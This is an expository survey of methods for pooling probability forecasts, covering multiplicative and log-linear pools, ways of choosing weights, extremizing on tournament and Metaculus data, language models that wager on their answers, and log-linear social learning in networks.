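Easwaran and colleagues suppose that someone expects a peer to report the probability q with a frequency proportional to q if the event happens, and to 1 − q if it doesn't. If the peer rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, a report of 0.9 has probability 9/55 in the first case and 1/55 in the second. Hearing 0.9 then multiplies the odds by 9, as the multiplicative pool does. The peer may also favour some numbers, such as those close to one half. This multiplies both probabilities of a report by the same factor, which cancels from their ratio. The multiplicative pool therefore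 matches Bayes' rule for many different likelihoods, and a person can use it without knowing which is right.

Decision analysts had reached similar rules earlier. Morris showed in 1977, in *Combining Expert Judgments*, that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's distribution by their own prior and rescale. Bordley (1982), in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*, derived a multiplicative formula from axioms. Easwaran and colleagues explain that it resembles their own rule for a person who consults several experts, except that it gives each expert a weight. If ℓ₀ is the decision maker's log-odds before hearing the experts, the weighted rule is

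new log-odds = ℓ₀ + w₁(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + … + wₙ(ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Each expert's report affects the result only to the extent that it differs from the decision maker's prior belief. If the decision maker starts at 0.7 and two experts with weights of one both report 0.8, the result is 0.87. If the weights are one half, the result is 0.8, which is the log-linear pool of the experts' reports alone.

In this form, the weights always sum to one, because ℓ₀ has a weight of 1 − (w₁ + … + wₙ), which is negative if the experts' weights sum to more than one. The group can then repair the multiplicative pool's failure of external Bayesianity by also updating ℓ₀ on a test result that everyone has learned, because the negative weight cancels the repeated counting. Easwaran and colleagues recommend this correction for evidence that everyone shares.

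Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, show that Bayesian updating on expert reports can lead to either multiplying or averaging probabilities, depending on what the decision maker is willing to specify. If the experts are independent both given that the event occurs and given that it does not, Bayes' theorem leads to a product formula similar to Bordley's. If the decision maker specifies only the mean of the distribution of the reports, and requires the formula to meet a consistency condition, the result is a linear pool that includes the decision maker's own probability.

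Critics of the multiplicative rule argue that it hides the hardest judgement, which is how far opinions depend on each other. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, a 1986 reply to Morris, objects that a decision maker who uses the rule cannot represent any dependence between their own assessment and the expert's. Calibrating the expert properly requires the complicated likelihood that the rule was meant to avoid. Easwaran and colleagues partly accept this, since they offer the rule as a heuristic and regard full Bayesian updating as the standard. In their example, someone with a probability of 0.8 meets two people who are both at 0.6, and multiplying the odds gives 0.9. If the two people had already combined their opinions with each other, both would report 0.69. Multiplying the odds would then give 0.95, although nobody had learned anything new, because each of the two opinions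 would be counted twice.

### When log-linear pooling gives the full Bayesian answer

Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, describe conditions under which the log-linear pool gives the exact Bayesian answer even though the members have different private information. The members share a prior that gives every state of the world a positive probability. Each then learns that the true state lies in some set, everyone knows which sets each member could have learned about, and each announces a full distribution over the states. The log-linear pool then equals the prior updated on everything the members have learned between them, and it is the only pool that always does. The linear pool gives this result only when everyone has learned the same thing.

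This doesn't contradict the case of the two experts with independent evidence, for whom the log-linear pool gives 0.8 instead of 0.94, because those experts report only the probability of the event. Suppose instead that they report a probability for every combination of the event and two test results, where each expert sees one test that is right 80% of the time. After a positive result, each expert gives zero probability to every state in which their own test is negative. Only two states then have a nonzero probability in both reports. Both tests are positive in these states, and the event happens in only one of them. Each expert gives 0.64 to the state in which the event happens and 0.04 to the other, so the log-linear pool gives odds of 16 and a probability of 0.94.

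In these full reports, the zeros reflect the private evidence, and the ratios between the remaining states reflect only the prior. Everyone shares the prior, so it should count once, and it does when the weights sum to one. Any positive weights with that sum give the same result. When the experts report only 0.8, that number combines their evidence with the prior, and no choice of weights can separate the two without further information.

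Baccelli and Stewart acknowledge that these are strong demands, and that much of the appeal of pooling is that it needs little information. They partly relax both main assumptions. The members' priors can differ as long as their reports are proportional on the states nobody has ruled out. To compare two events, the group needs the members' probabilities only for the states in those events. But people who could list every state, including each other's possible evidence, could usually just say what they had observed. The theorem is therefore better at explaining why the log-linear pool handles zeros correctly in some cases than at justifying its use on the single probabilities that experts normally supply.

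### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues also measured how much a mismatched rule worsens the logarithmic score, simulating 100,000 rounds for each way of producing the reports. The figures below are each rule's extra loss, in bits per question, compared with a forecaster who knows the correct probability given both reports.

| How the reports arise | Linear pool | Log-linear pool | Multiplicative pool |
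|---|---|---|---|
| A question has two possible meanings, and each report is right for one of them | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Two calibrated models have independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Two models have independent evidence and double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In the first case, "Cambridge" in a question could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. In the second, one model receives an image and the other receives the accompanying text.

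The loss in bits corresponds to lost wealth for a gambler who repeatedly bets at even odds and splits their wealth between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled probability. A gambler losing 0.070 bits per round ends 100 rounds with 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, of the wealth of someone who splits theirs by the correct probabilities.

The log-linear pool has the smallest worst-case loss of the three rules in these cases, so it is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the sources. But this result depends on which cases the simulation includes. In one case, the reports were the chances that each of two independent attempts would succeed, and the question was whether at least one would. The linear and log-linear pools both lost 0.214 bits, and the multiplicative pool lost 0.269. The correct rule there is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, because the reports concern two different events.

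Leaving out the prior correction also makes the pool perform worse. With a prior of 0.3 and independent evidence, the uncorrected multiplicative pool lost 0.056 bits per question. Its probabilities are too low because it counts the low prior twice. For two reports of 0.8, it gives 0.94 instead of 0.97. Tammet and colleagues say that the probabilities are too high, but their formula implies the opposite.

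Each simulation builds in the assumptions that make one rule exact, so the results confirm the algebra and measure the loss from using the wrong rule. They cannot show which of the simulated processes best describes real experts. Tammet and colleagues assume that the amounts of overlap and exaggeration are known and leave estimating them to other work.

### When nobody knows the overlap

An analyst who receives two reports of 0.8 usually has no record of what the experts read or whom they talked to. Dietrich and List acknowledge that real cases often lie between fully shared and fully private information. Some evidence may reach only part of the group, which requires a more complicated pool. Private evidence may also be correlated, and then multiplying likelihood ratios is wrong.

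It can be unclear what counts as shared evidence. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two people who sort male chicks from female ones by eye and cannot explain how they do it. Looking at the same chick, one is 70% sure that it is male and the other is 90% sure. If they respond to different features, their judgements may be nearly independent, and multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.95. If they respond to the same features and differ only in how they weigh them, the log-linear pool's 0.82 is more reasonable. The same problem arises when two radiologists read the same scan, so an analyst cannot infer from shared data alone that the weights should sum to one.

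The objection is serious, but an analyst can limit the damage. For the two experts who report 0.8, the three candidate answers have the following expected losses in bits.

| True situation | Report 0.80 | Report 0.89 | Report 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | 0 | 0.048 | 0.166 |
| Half shared | 0.041 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Independent evidence | 0.117 | 0.024 | 0 |

The middle answer never loses more than 0.048 bits, while the other two can lose over 0.1. Treating shared evidence as independent is worse than treating independent evidence as shared, because the logarithmic score penalizes false confidence heavily. An analyst who can assign probabilities to the three situations should use them as weights to average the three answers, since exactly one of the situations holds. With equal probabilities, the result is 0.88. This average is a linear pool, which is the right way to combine the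 answers, although it would be the wrong way to combine the experts' evidence.

For a continuous quantity, the overlap mainly affects how certain the pool is. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, one test run of a model finds 12 failures in 20 tasks and another finds 18 in 20. The log-linear pool of the two resulting distributions treats the runs as a single run with 15 failures in 20, while the multiplicative pool treats them as one with 30 in 40. Both put the failure rate at about 0.73 or 0.74, but the standard deviation is 0.093 for the log-linear pool and 0.067 for the multiplicative pool. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) also describes the multiplicative rule as adding another person's evidence to one's own when the opinions concern an objective chance. If some tasks may have appeared in both runs, the log-linear pool avoids counting them twice, but it effectively discards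 half the data if none did.

Some decisions do not depend on the overlap. Tammet and colleagues prove that when two people report on a yes-or-no question, the linear, log-linear and multiplicative pools all exceed one half exactly when the two reports sum to more than one. Someone who acts on whichever outcome is more likely will therefore make the same choice with any of the three. The overlap matters if the threshold for action is 0.9, because the log-linear pool of two reports of 0.8 is below the threshold and the multiplicative pool is above it.

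If the experts are available, the analyst can ask them for c instead of guessing it. Each expert could say what probability they would have given if they had seen only the shared evidence. This is much easier than giving a likelihood for every possible report, although people may find it hard to work out what they would have believed without some of their evidence.

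## Choosing weights and testing the pool on forecasts

The overlap in the experts' evidence affects what the weights should sum to, but an analyst must also decide how to divide that sum among the experts. The analyst may have only the experts' reports, or may also have data on the quantity in question or a record of past forecasts. Most of the methods below keep the sum at one and determine only how to divide it.

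### Weights from the reports alone

Equal weights are the obvious choice when nothing distinguishes the experts, but they do not give everyone equal influence. Carvalho and colleagues compare several methods on an example from 1994, in which experts A, B, C and D estimate the probability that a unit survives a trial as 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70. The example represents each estimate by the most spread-out beta distribution with that mean. A's parameters are (18.10, 0.955), as if A had seen about 19 trials, while D's are (1.98, 0.848), as if D had seen fewer than three. The log-linear pool averages the parameters, so with equal weights A's estimate counts nearly seven times as much as D's. The pooled mean is 0.90, although the four estimates average 0.84.

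An analyst who knows almost nothing about the experts' reliability could instead choose the weights that maximise the pool's entropy, making it as spread out as possible. In the survival example, this gives D all the weight. On a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, so the method pulls the pool towards that value. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, weights of 0.62 and 0.38 give exactly 0.5. If a third expert reports 0.5, infinitely many sets of weights give that result, and we can no longer learn anything about the experts from the weights. The method also favours vague reports. If one expert has good evidence for 0.95 and another says 0.6 for lack of evidence, the second gets all the weight.

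Another method chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the KL divergences from each expert's distribution to the pool. In Abbas's scoring problem, by contrast, the weights are fixed and the distribution varies. By the second identity in that discussion, the sum equals a constant plus n · KL(m‖p), where m is the equally weighted linear pool and p the log-linear pool. The method therefore finds the log-linear pool closest to m. On a yes-or-no question it can match m exactly, so for 0.3 and 0.8 it returns 0.55, with weights of 0.53 and 0.47. This gives an analyst who has a reason to prefer the log-linear pool to the linear one a reason to hesitate before using the method.

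Rufo, Martín and Pérez (2012), in *Log-Linear Pool to Combine Prior Distributions*, choose the weights by comparing the pool with what data alone would suggest. Their calibration method starts with a "noninformative" prior, which statisticians design to let the data dominate. It updates this prior on each data set that an experiment might produce and measures the KL divergence from the resulting posterior to the pool. It then picks the weights that minimize the average divergence over the possible data sets.

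Averaging the updated distributions over all the data sets that the noninformative prior predicts gives back that prior. The identity used above therefore applies again, and the best weights are those that bring the pool closest to the noninformative prior. This explains why, as Rufo and colleagues report, the method generally selects the most diffuse pool when the decision maker has no other information. The averaging step fails for the many noninformative priors that do not integrate to one, such as a flat prior over all real numbers, and Rufo and colleagues offer an alternative procedure for these.

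The example also includes an experiment in which nine of ten units survived, so the methods can be compared by the probability each pool assigned to that result.

| Method | Weights for A, B, C, D | Mean before the data | Probability of nine in ten | Mean after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 each | 0.90 | 0.254 | 0.90 |
| Smallest KL divergence to the experts | 0.04, 0.96, 0, 0 | 0.82 | 0.223 | 0.87 |
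| Maximum entropy, and Rufo and colleagues' method | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.70 | 0.163 | 0.86 |

Two of the methods gave all the weight to D, whose distribution predicted the result worst of the four. One experiment cannot show that these methods usually produce poor weights, but none of the methods uses any information about who tends to be right. After only ten trials the choice of weights hardly mattered, because the means had all moved to between 0.86 and 0.90. The choice matters much more for a forecast of a single event, where no trials will follow.

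### A prior on the weights

Carvalho and colleagues prefer to treat the weights as unknown and learn them from data with Bayes' rule. Their simplest prior is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

(w₁ · w₂ · … · wₙ)^(x − 1)

With x = 1, every set of weights is equally likely. They recommend x = 1/10, which makes it likely that one expert has most of the weight, without favouring any particular expert. They do so because an expert whose distribution is very concentrated dominates most evenly weighted pools. With x = 1, pools close to the other experts' opinions are then so improbable that even a lot of data cannot give those experts much weight.

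If θ is the unknown quantity, the updated distribution of the weights is

p(w given the data) ∝ p(w) · ∫ p(data given θ) · p(θ given w) dθ

A set of weights gains probability if the data were likely under its pool. The constant Z changes with the weights, so the analyst must recalculate it for each set, which can be slow when θ has many dimensions.

Observing nine survivals in ten moved the average weights only to 0.26, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.23. A more flexible prior, the logistic-normal, gave 0.27, 0.24, 0.31 and 0.18. These latter weights are close to 0.27, 0.24, 0.30 and 0.19, the probabilities that each expert's distribution is the right one, assuming exactly one is.

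Carvalho and colleagues estimated a pooling weight from data on a 1978 influenza outbreak in which 512 of the 763 boys at an English boarding school fell ill. They pooled two priors for the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. One was a vague prior that followed from their assumptions about rates of infection and recovery, and the other was an informative prior with a mean of 1.5, based on earlier influenza outbreaks. With a uniform prior on the vague prior's weight, the data raised the average weight from 0.5 to 0.77. The estimated reproduction number was 3.02 with the vague prior alone, lowest with equal weights, and in between with the estimated weight. The outbreak had spread unusually fast, probably because the boys had never been exposed to the strain, so it was right to discount the earlier outbreaks. But the 95% interval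 for the weight ran from 0.21 to 0.99, so the data left it very uncertain.

In another application, to the bowhead whale population, the data barely changed the weight's distribution. Its average was 0.40, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.91, and the population estimates were almost the same whatever the weight.

More data do not necessarily reduce uncertainty about the weights. In a test with three experts whose means were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, 10,000 trials with a success rate of one half favoured the expert at 0.5 but left considerable uncertainty. By the formula above, once the trials have determined θ, further trials add no information about the weights. The posterior on the weights is then proportional to their prior times the density that each pool gives to that value of θ, so all the trials together provide a single test of the experts. Carvalho and colleagues expect the weights to converge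 if the data come from such a model, but for a fixed θ the formula implies that some uncertainty will always remain. To learn which expert to trust, an analyst needs their opinions on many quantities.

### Learning weights from a sequence of outcomes

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, study an analyst who pools the same experts' forecasts over T rounds. In each round, the analyst sets the weights, the experts report, and the analyst then learns the outcome and incurs a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the pool gave that outcome. The analyst's regret is their total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight. A good method keeps regret growing more slowly than T, so that average regret per round approaches zero.

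The analyst must choose the weights before seeing the experts' reports. An analyst who chose them afterward could pick weights for each question that reproduced the linear pool, or almost any other forecast, without learning about the experts.

For scores with a limited range, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* chooses the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that would have improved the last score. This works because a pool's score under its matching rule is a concave function of the weights, so the method cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally best. The log-linear pool's logarithmic score is also concave, but it has no lower limit.

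Suppose there are 100 rounds and the analyst starts by giving at least half the weight to expert 1. In the first round, expert 1 assigns probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ to the outcome that occurs, and expert 2 assigns it one half. The pool's loss is at least 50, while expert 2 loses 0.69. If expert 2 then assigns probability 1 to the actual outcome in every remaining round, the analyst can never make up the difference. However long the series, an opponent can make expert 1's first report extreme enough to keep the average regret near one half. The linear pool with equal weights would have lost at most 1.39 in the first round, and other researchers had already found good methods for learning its weights under the logarithmic score.

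Neyman and Roughgarden avoid the problem by assuming that the experts are calibrated, so that outcomes to which an expert gives 10% happen 10% of the time. An opponent may still choose how the experts' reports relate to one another. A calibrated expert can suffer a very large log loss, but the largest losses are rare. An outcome to which the expert gives probability p happens with probability p and causes a loss of −ln p, so it contributes p · (−ln p) to the expected loss, which is never more than 0.37.

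Neyman and Roughgarden's algorithm starts with equal weights and compares each expert's logarithmic score with the score expected under the pooled forecast. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the pooled probability is 0.567 and the expected scores are −0.84 and −0.82. If the event happens, the actual scores are −1.20 and −0.22, so weight moves to the expert who reported 0.8. The update uses online mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent, with a penalty that makes small weights change slowly. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the expected regret grows no faster than a constant times √T · ln T. The result still holds if the experts are only roughly calibrated, as long as no expert understates an outcome's probability by more than a fixed factor.

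Because the guarantee covers the worst case, the algorithm changes the weights very slowly. With ten experts and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the published step size is about 0.00005 (for one of the permitted penalties). If an expert beat the pool's expectations by 0.5 in every round, their weight would rise only from 0.1 to about 0.1005. Someone with a real record of 1,000 forecasts would want larger steps and would have to give up the guarantee. The weights also always sum to one, so this method cannot correct for independent evidence, however long the record.

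### Tournament forecasts

Most tests of extremizing use forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a geopolitical forecasting tournament launched in 2010 by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 events. They multiplied the average log-odds by a single factor, and this beat several widely used methods. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, those methods included the mean, the median and the log-linear pool, and the comparison used the Brier score (mean squared error). The researchers estimated from the same forecasts that the best factor lay between 1.16 and 3.92. If the average log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.70, the low end of this range gives 0.73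 and the high end gives 0.97.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, analysed 80 two-option questions from the tournament's first year, in which 1,973 people took part. For each question, they split the forecasters into two halves by self-rated expertise and gave older forecasts less weight. They then took the mean or median of the probabilities and multiplied the log-odds of the result by a factor. Extremizing a log-linear pool instead multiplies the average of the forecasters' log-odds.

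| Forecasters | Combined by | Best factor | Brier score without it | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The mean needs a larger factor than the median because probabilities cannot go above one or below zero. If the best forecast is 0.9, individual forecasts can miss by much more below it than above it, which pulls the mean towards one half. Averaging log-odds largely avoids this, so a factor chosen for averaged probabilities will usually be too large for a log-linear pool. The less expert group needed larger factors, which fits the idea that each member knew a smaller share of what the whole group knew.

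These gains are probably too large, because Baron and colleagues chose each factor to minimise the Brier score on the same questions they scored. A factor of one leaves the forecast unchanged, so the best factor can never do worse than the original forecast on the data used to choose it. They found that leaving out one question at a time changed the factors little. But they dropped a question they thought misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of one half. Extremizing makes such a forecast worse, so dropping the question favoured extremizing. They report that in later research the best factor was sometimes below one.

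In a later paper on information diversity from the same project, Satopää and colleagues also write that extremizing generally improved the project's averages. They find that a model of who knows what outperforms other model-based methods. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) applied many aggregators to tournament forecasts and separated bias, noise and information as possible sources of improvement.

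Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, used all four years of the tournament, with 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 questions. The benchmark averaged recent probabilities, giving more weight to people who had better records and updated more often. Martin extremized this average by a factor of 1.5, taken from earlier work. The extremized average reached an AUC of 0.985, higher than the logistic regressions and the Bayesian networks, although Martin had expected the more complex Bayesian networks to beat it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not.

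Martin did not fit the factor, but the result is not evidence that 1.5 was a good choice. Extremizing preserves the order of the forecasts, and the AUC depends only on their order, so any positive factor, including 1 (no extremizing), would have given the same AUC of 0.985. The result does support a simple weighted average over more elaborate models.

### Averaged probabilities and averaged odds

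*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compares pooling rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The scores below give more weight to recent forecasts, and lower is better.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Mean log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
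| Mean probability, factor 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Mean log-odds, factor 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Mean log-odds, factor from theory, starting point 0.50 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Mean log-odds, factor from theory, starting point 0.36 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The log-linear pool, here the mean log-odds, beat the linear pool on both scores. Most of the difference disappears when both are extremized, which suggests that the linear pool's main fault on these questions was underconfidence. Weighting forecasts by recency mattered more than either choice. When all forecasts counted equally, the log-linear pool's logarithmic loss rose from 0.370 to 0.410, more than the gap between the two pools.

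Sevilla fitted the factors of 1.55 and 1.60 to the same questions used to test them, which risks overfitting. The "factor from theory" avoids this risk because it comes from a worst-case analysis by Neyman and Roughgarden and depends only on the number of forecasters. It approaches √3 ≈ 1.73 as that number grows. It did almost exactly as well as the fitted factor, which is the best evidence here that extremizing helps for reasons other than overfitting. However, the analysis concerns averages of numerical estimates, and Sevilla assumed that it also applies to log-odds.

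The method in the last row moves the average away from 0.36 instead of one half, because 36% of the questions resolved positively. With a factor of 1.73, an average of 0.50 becomes 0.60. This correction makes sense if forecasters start from a common base rate, but Sevilla computed the rate from the questions being scored, so a forecaster could not have known it. A fair test would use the rate among earlier questions. Sevilla found that the rate had been fairly stable, so such a test might still show a gain.

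The best extremizing factor depends on the scoring rule. On 847 Metaculus questions, multiplying the mean log-odds by 2.5 lowered the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.115 but raised the logarithmic loss from 0.370 to 0.386. Extremizing a probability of 0.85 by the same factor gives 0.987. If the event then fails to happen, the quadratic penalty rises by about a third, from 0.72 to 0.97, while the logarithmic loss more than doubles, from 1.90 to 4.35. A factor near 2.5 would therefore be a poor choice for a log-linear pool on Metaculus if the forecasts' users care about rare surprises, although it suited Baron and colleagues' averages under the Brier score.

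Metaculus at the time accepted only probabilities from 1% to 99%, which kept out the near-zero reports that can badly distort a log-linear pool. Martin similarly replaced forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999. Results from such data are weak evidence of how well averaging log-odds would work if people could report probabilities like one in a million.

### Language models that bet on their answers

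The weights so far stay the same from question to question, or change slowly. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, a paper from July, let language models set their own weights on each question by betting. Each model reports a distribution and a wager w, and then receives

w · (its score − the other models' average score − c · w)

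where the average weights the other models by their wagers and c is a positive constant. If a model expects to beat the others by A, it maximises w·A − c·w² and bets A/(2c), or nothing if A is negative. Expected advantages of 0.10 and 0.02 thus lead to weights of 0.83 and 0.17. The score is proper and the wager only multiplies it, so each model does best by reporting what it believes. For the log-linear pool, a wager of zero has a further benefit. It removes the model's veto, since any positive probability raised to the power zero is one.

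The experiments used four small open models with seven to nine billion parameters each. Luo and colleagues left the models unchanged. For each model, they trained a small network that sets the model's wagers based on its internal state. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, both in percent. Calibration error is the average gap between a pool's confidence and how often it is right. In both PubMedQA tests, one model received a relevant abstract, and in the second test another model received an irrelevant one.

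| Test | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, wagers, linear | Accuracy, wagers, log-linear | Calibration error, linear | Calibration error, log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 76.5 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| PubMedQA, relevant abstract | 76.5 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
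| PubMedQA, with an irrelevant one too | 74.6 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 11.9 | 4.1 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the two pools perform similarly and that the wagers matter more than the pooling rule. This is fair for accuracy, where the wagers added 1.6 to 6.6 points over equal weights and neither pool was consistently ahead. But the log-linear pool had the lower calibration error in all five tests, by a wide margin in most. That difference matters to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves rather than just acting on the most probable answer.

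These questions have known answers, and the paper's one forecasting test uses synthetic data, so the results may not carry over to real events. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the best single model did about as well as the pools. The other recent work on language models in this area provides less evidence about accuracy. *LLM-Prior* uses equal weights to pool distributions written by a language model, but checks only that two weak, opposed opinions about a coin combine sensibly.

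### Which differences hold up

The estimated factors differ a lot, and few of them come from a test on new questions.

| Study | What it extremized | Factor | Where the factor came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satopää and colleagues (2014) | Mean log-odds | 1.16 to 3.92 | Same 69 events |
| Baron and colleagues | Mean or median probability | 1.78 to 3.08 | Same 80 questions |
| Sevilla | Mean log-odds or mean probability | 1.50 to 1.60 | Same 899 questions |
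| Sevilla | Mean log-odds | About 1.73 | Theory |
| Martin | Weighted mean probability | 1.5 | Earlier work, but the AUC cannot test it |

Some extremizing improved the Brier score both in the tournament and on Metaculus, and a moderate factor also improved the logarithmic loss on Metaculus. Extremizing therefore seems to help large crowds reliably, but the best factor seems to vary. Metaculus forecasters could see the community's forecast, which probably made their information overlap more and may explain why the factors were smaller there. A factor of 1.5 moves a combined forecast of 0.70 to 0.78, and a factor of 3.08 moves it to 0.93. An analyst without a record of similar questions should use a factor near 1.5.

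The advantage of averaging log-odds over averaging probabilities also appears in both settings. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* cites the tournament results as evidence that log-linear pooling often outperforms linear pooling, but it also says that linear pooling frequently beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit. These statements are compatible because overfitting comes from estimating weights and factors from too little data, and an equally weighted log-linear pool has none to estimate. The good record of simple averages therefore counts more against complicated weights than against averaging log-odds.

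Evidence from machine learning also suggests that both pools are safe choices. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that the log-linear pool, the linear pool and every power mean between them never have a worse logarithmic score than the members' average, while any power mean outside that range can. In their experiments with ensembles of image and text classifiers, the best rule was in or near that range, but was not always one of the two pools. On the Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts and extremizing moderately each helped at least about as much as switching from one pool to the other.

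## The log-linear rule in models of social learning

In the earlier sections, one analyst or committee pooled a set of reports once. In a social network, everyone pools repeatedly, so the beliefs people combine at each step already include the results of earlier pooling. Much of the research on social learning uses the log-linear pool for this repeated step, and researchers have proposed several reasons why people or devices would combine beliefs this way.

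### The network model

The model has a finite set of possible states of the world, one of which is true throughout. Each agent, a person or a device, sees the beliefs of its neighbours in a network, where some links may run in one direction only. Most researchers assume that the network is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of links leads from every agent to every other.

In each period, an agent sees its neighbours' beliefs from the previous period and then receives a private signal. The agent knows each signal's probability under each state, but some signals are equally probable under two states, and an agent that receives only such signals cannot tell those states apart on its own. Agents share their beliefs but not their signals. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2011) justify this in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning* by pointing out that everyone's beliefs concern the same states,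 whereas a private signal may be a personal experience that others cannot interpret.

The log-linear update has two steps. Agent i first pools the beliefs it can see, including its own, into an interim belief:

interim beliefᵢ(θ) ∝ μ₁(θ)^aᵢ₁ · … · μₙ(θ)^aᵢₙ

μⱼ(θ) is agent j's latest probability for state θ, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, which is zero if i cannot see j. For now, each agent's weights sum to one. Agent i then applies Bayes' rule to its own signal, using the interim belief as the prior.

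The normalising constants cancel from the ratio between any two states. Let xᵢ(t) be agent i's log-odds of one state against another after period t, and yᵢ(t) the log-likelihood ratio of its signal in that period. Then

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁·x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙ·xₙ(t) + yᵢ(t+1)

or, with all the weights in a matrix A, x(t+1) = A·x(t) + y(t+1). If everyone starts at even odds, repeated substitution gives

x(t) = y(t) + A·y(t−1) + A²·y(t−2) + … + Aᵗ⁻¹·y(1)

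An agent's log-odds are therefore a weighted sum of all the signals that have reached it, with weights given by the powers of A. Each row of A sums to one, so each row of its powers does too, and the signals from any one past period get a total weight of one.

The normalising constant cancels only when agents pool just their beliefs. In *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026), agents also pool their likelihoods, which are their views of what each signal means. The pooled likelihood has a separate normalising constant for each state, and the difference between the constants stays in the recursion as an extra term.

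Engineers often put the steps in the other order. In the version that *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (2026) calls traditional, each agent updates on its own signal and then pools its neighbours' updated beliefs. If all agents start with the same belief, the order affects only when beliefs are recorded, because the agents alternate between the same two steps either way. The engineers' belief at the end of a period is the interim belief at the start of the next period in the economists' version. A newer variant, "doubly non-Bayesian" learning, also raises each signal's likelihood to a power, which multiplies y by a constant.

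### Two farmers, two seasons

Suppose two farmers, Clara and Dev, each test a new seed every season. Clara's test favours the new seed 75% of the time if it is better than the old one and 25% of the time if it is worse, so a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and an unfavourable one a ratio of 1/3. Dev's tests are right two thirds of the time, so his ratios are 2 and 1/2. Clara gives her own belief a weight of 0.75 and Dev's a weight of 0.25, while Dev gives each a weight of 0.5. Both start with even odds that the new seed is better.

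In the first season, Clara's test favours the seed and Dev's does not. Her log-odds become 1.10 and his −0.69, which are probabilities of 0.75 and 0.33. Before the second season, they tell each other these probabilities. Clara's pooled log-odds are 0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 0.69 = 0.65, and Dev's are 0.20. In the second season both tests favour the seed, which adds 1.10 to Clara's log-odds and 0.69 to Dev's. Her log-odds are then 1.75 and his 0.90, which are probabilities of 0.85 and 0.71. Someone who had seen all four results would have odds of 3 × ½ × 3 × 2 = 9, a probability of 0.90.

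By the third season, Dev's first result counts for 0.31 in Clara's log-odds, up from 0.25 in the second. Part of this comes from her own earlier belief and part from Dev's, both of which already included the result.

### The DeGroot rule

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the older model of social influence in 1974. In it, each person starts with an opinion and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted arithmetic mean of the opinions around them. No one receives new evidence. Later researchers added private signals in two ways.

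One way keeps the two steps of the log-linear update but uses the linear pool for the interim belief. Jadbabaie and colleagues proposed the other in their working paper, which appeared in a journal in 2012. Each agent updates its own belief on its signal, and then averages the result with its neighbours' beliefs from the previous period:

new beliefᵢ = aᵢᵢ · (own belief updated on the signal) + sum over neighbours j of aᵢⱼ · μⱼ

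If no signals arrive after the start, this reduces to DeGroot's model. After the second season, the rules give the farmers the following probabilities that the seed is better.

| Rule | Clara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear pool, then Bayes' rule | 0.852 | 0.710 |
| Linear pool, then Bayes' rule | 0.845 | 0.703 |
| Jadbabaie and colleagues' rule | 0.758 | 0.625 |
| Bayes' rule with everything that has reached each farmer | 0.818 | 0.750 |

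The two-step rules barely differ here because nobody's belief is extreme. Jadbabaie and colleagues' rule lags behind because it gives new evidence only partial weight. Clara's second result raises her own belief from 0.75 to 0.90, but she gives that belief a weight of 0.75, so her final probability rises by 0.11 instead of 0.15.

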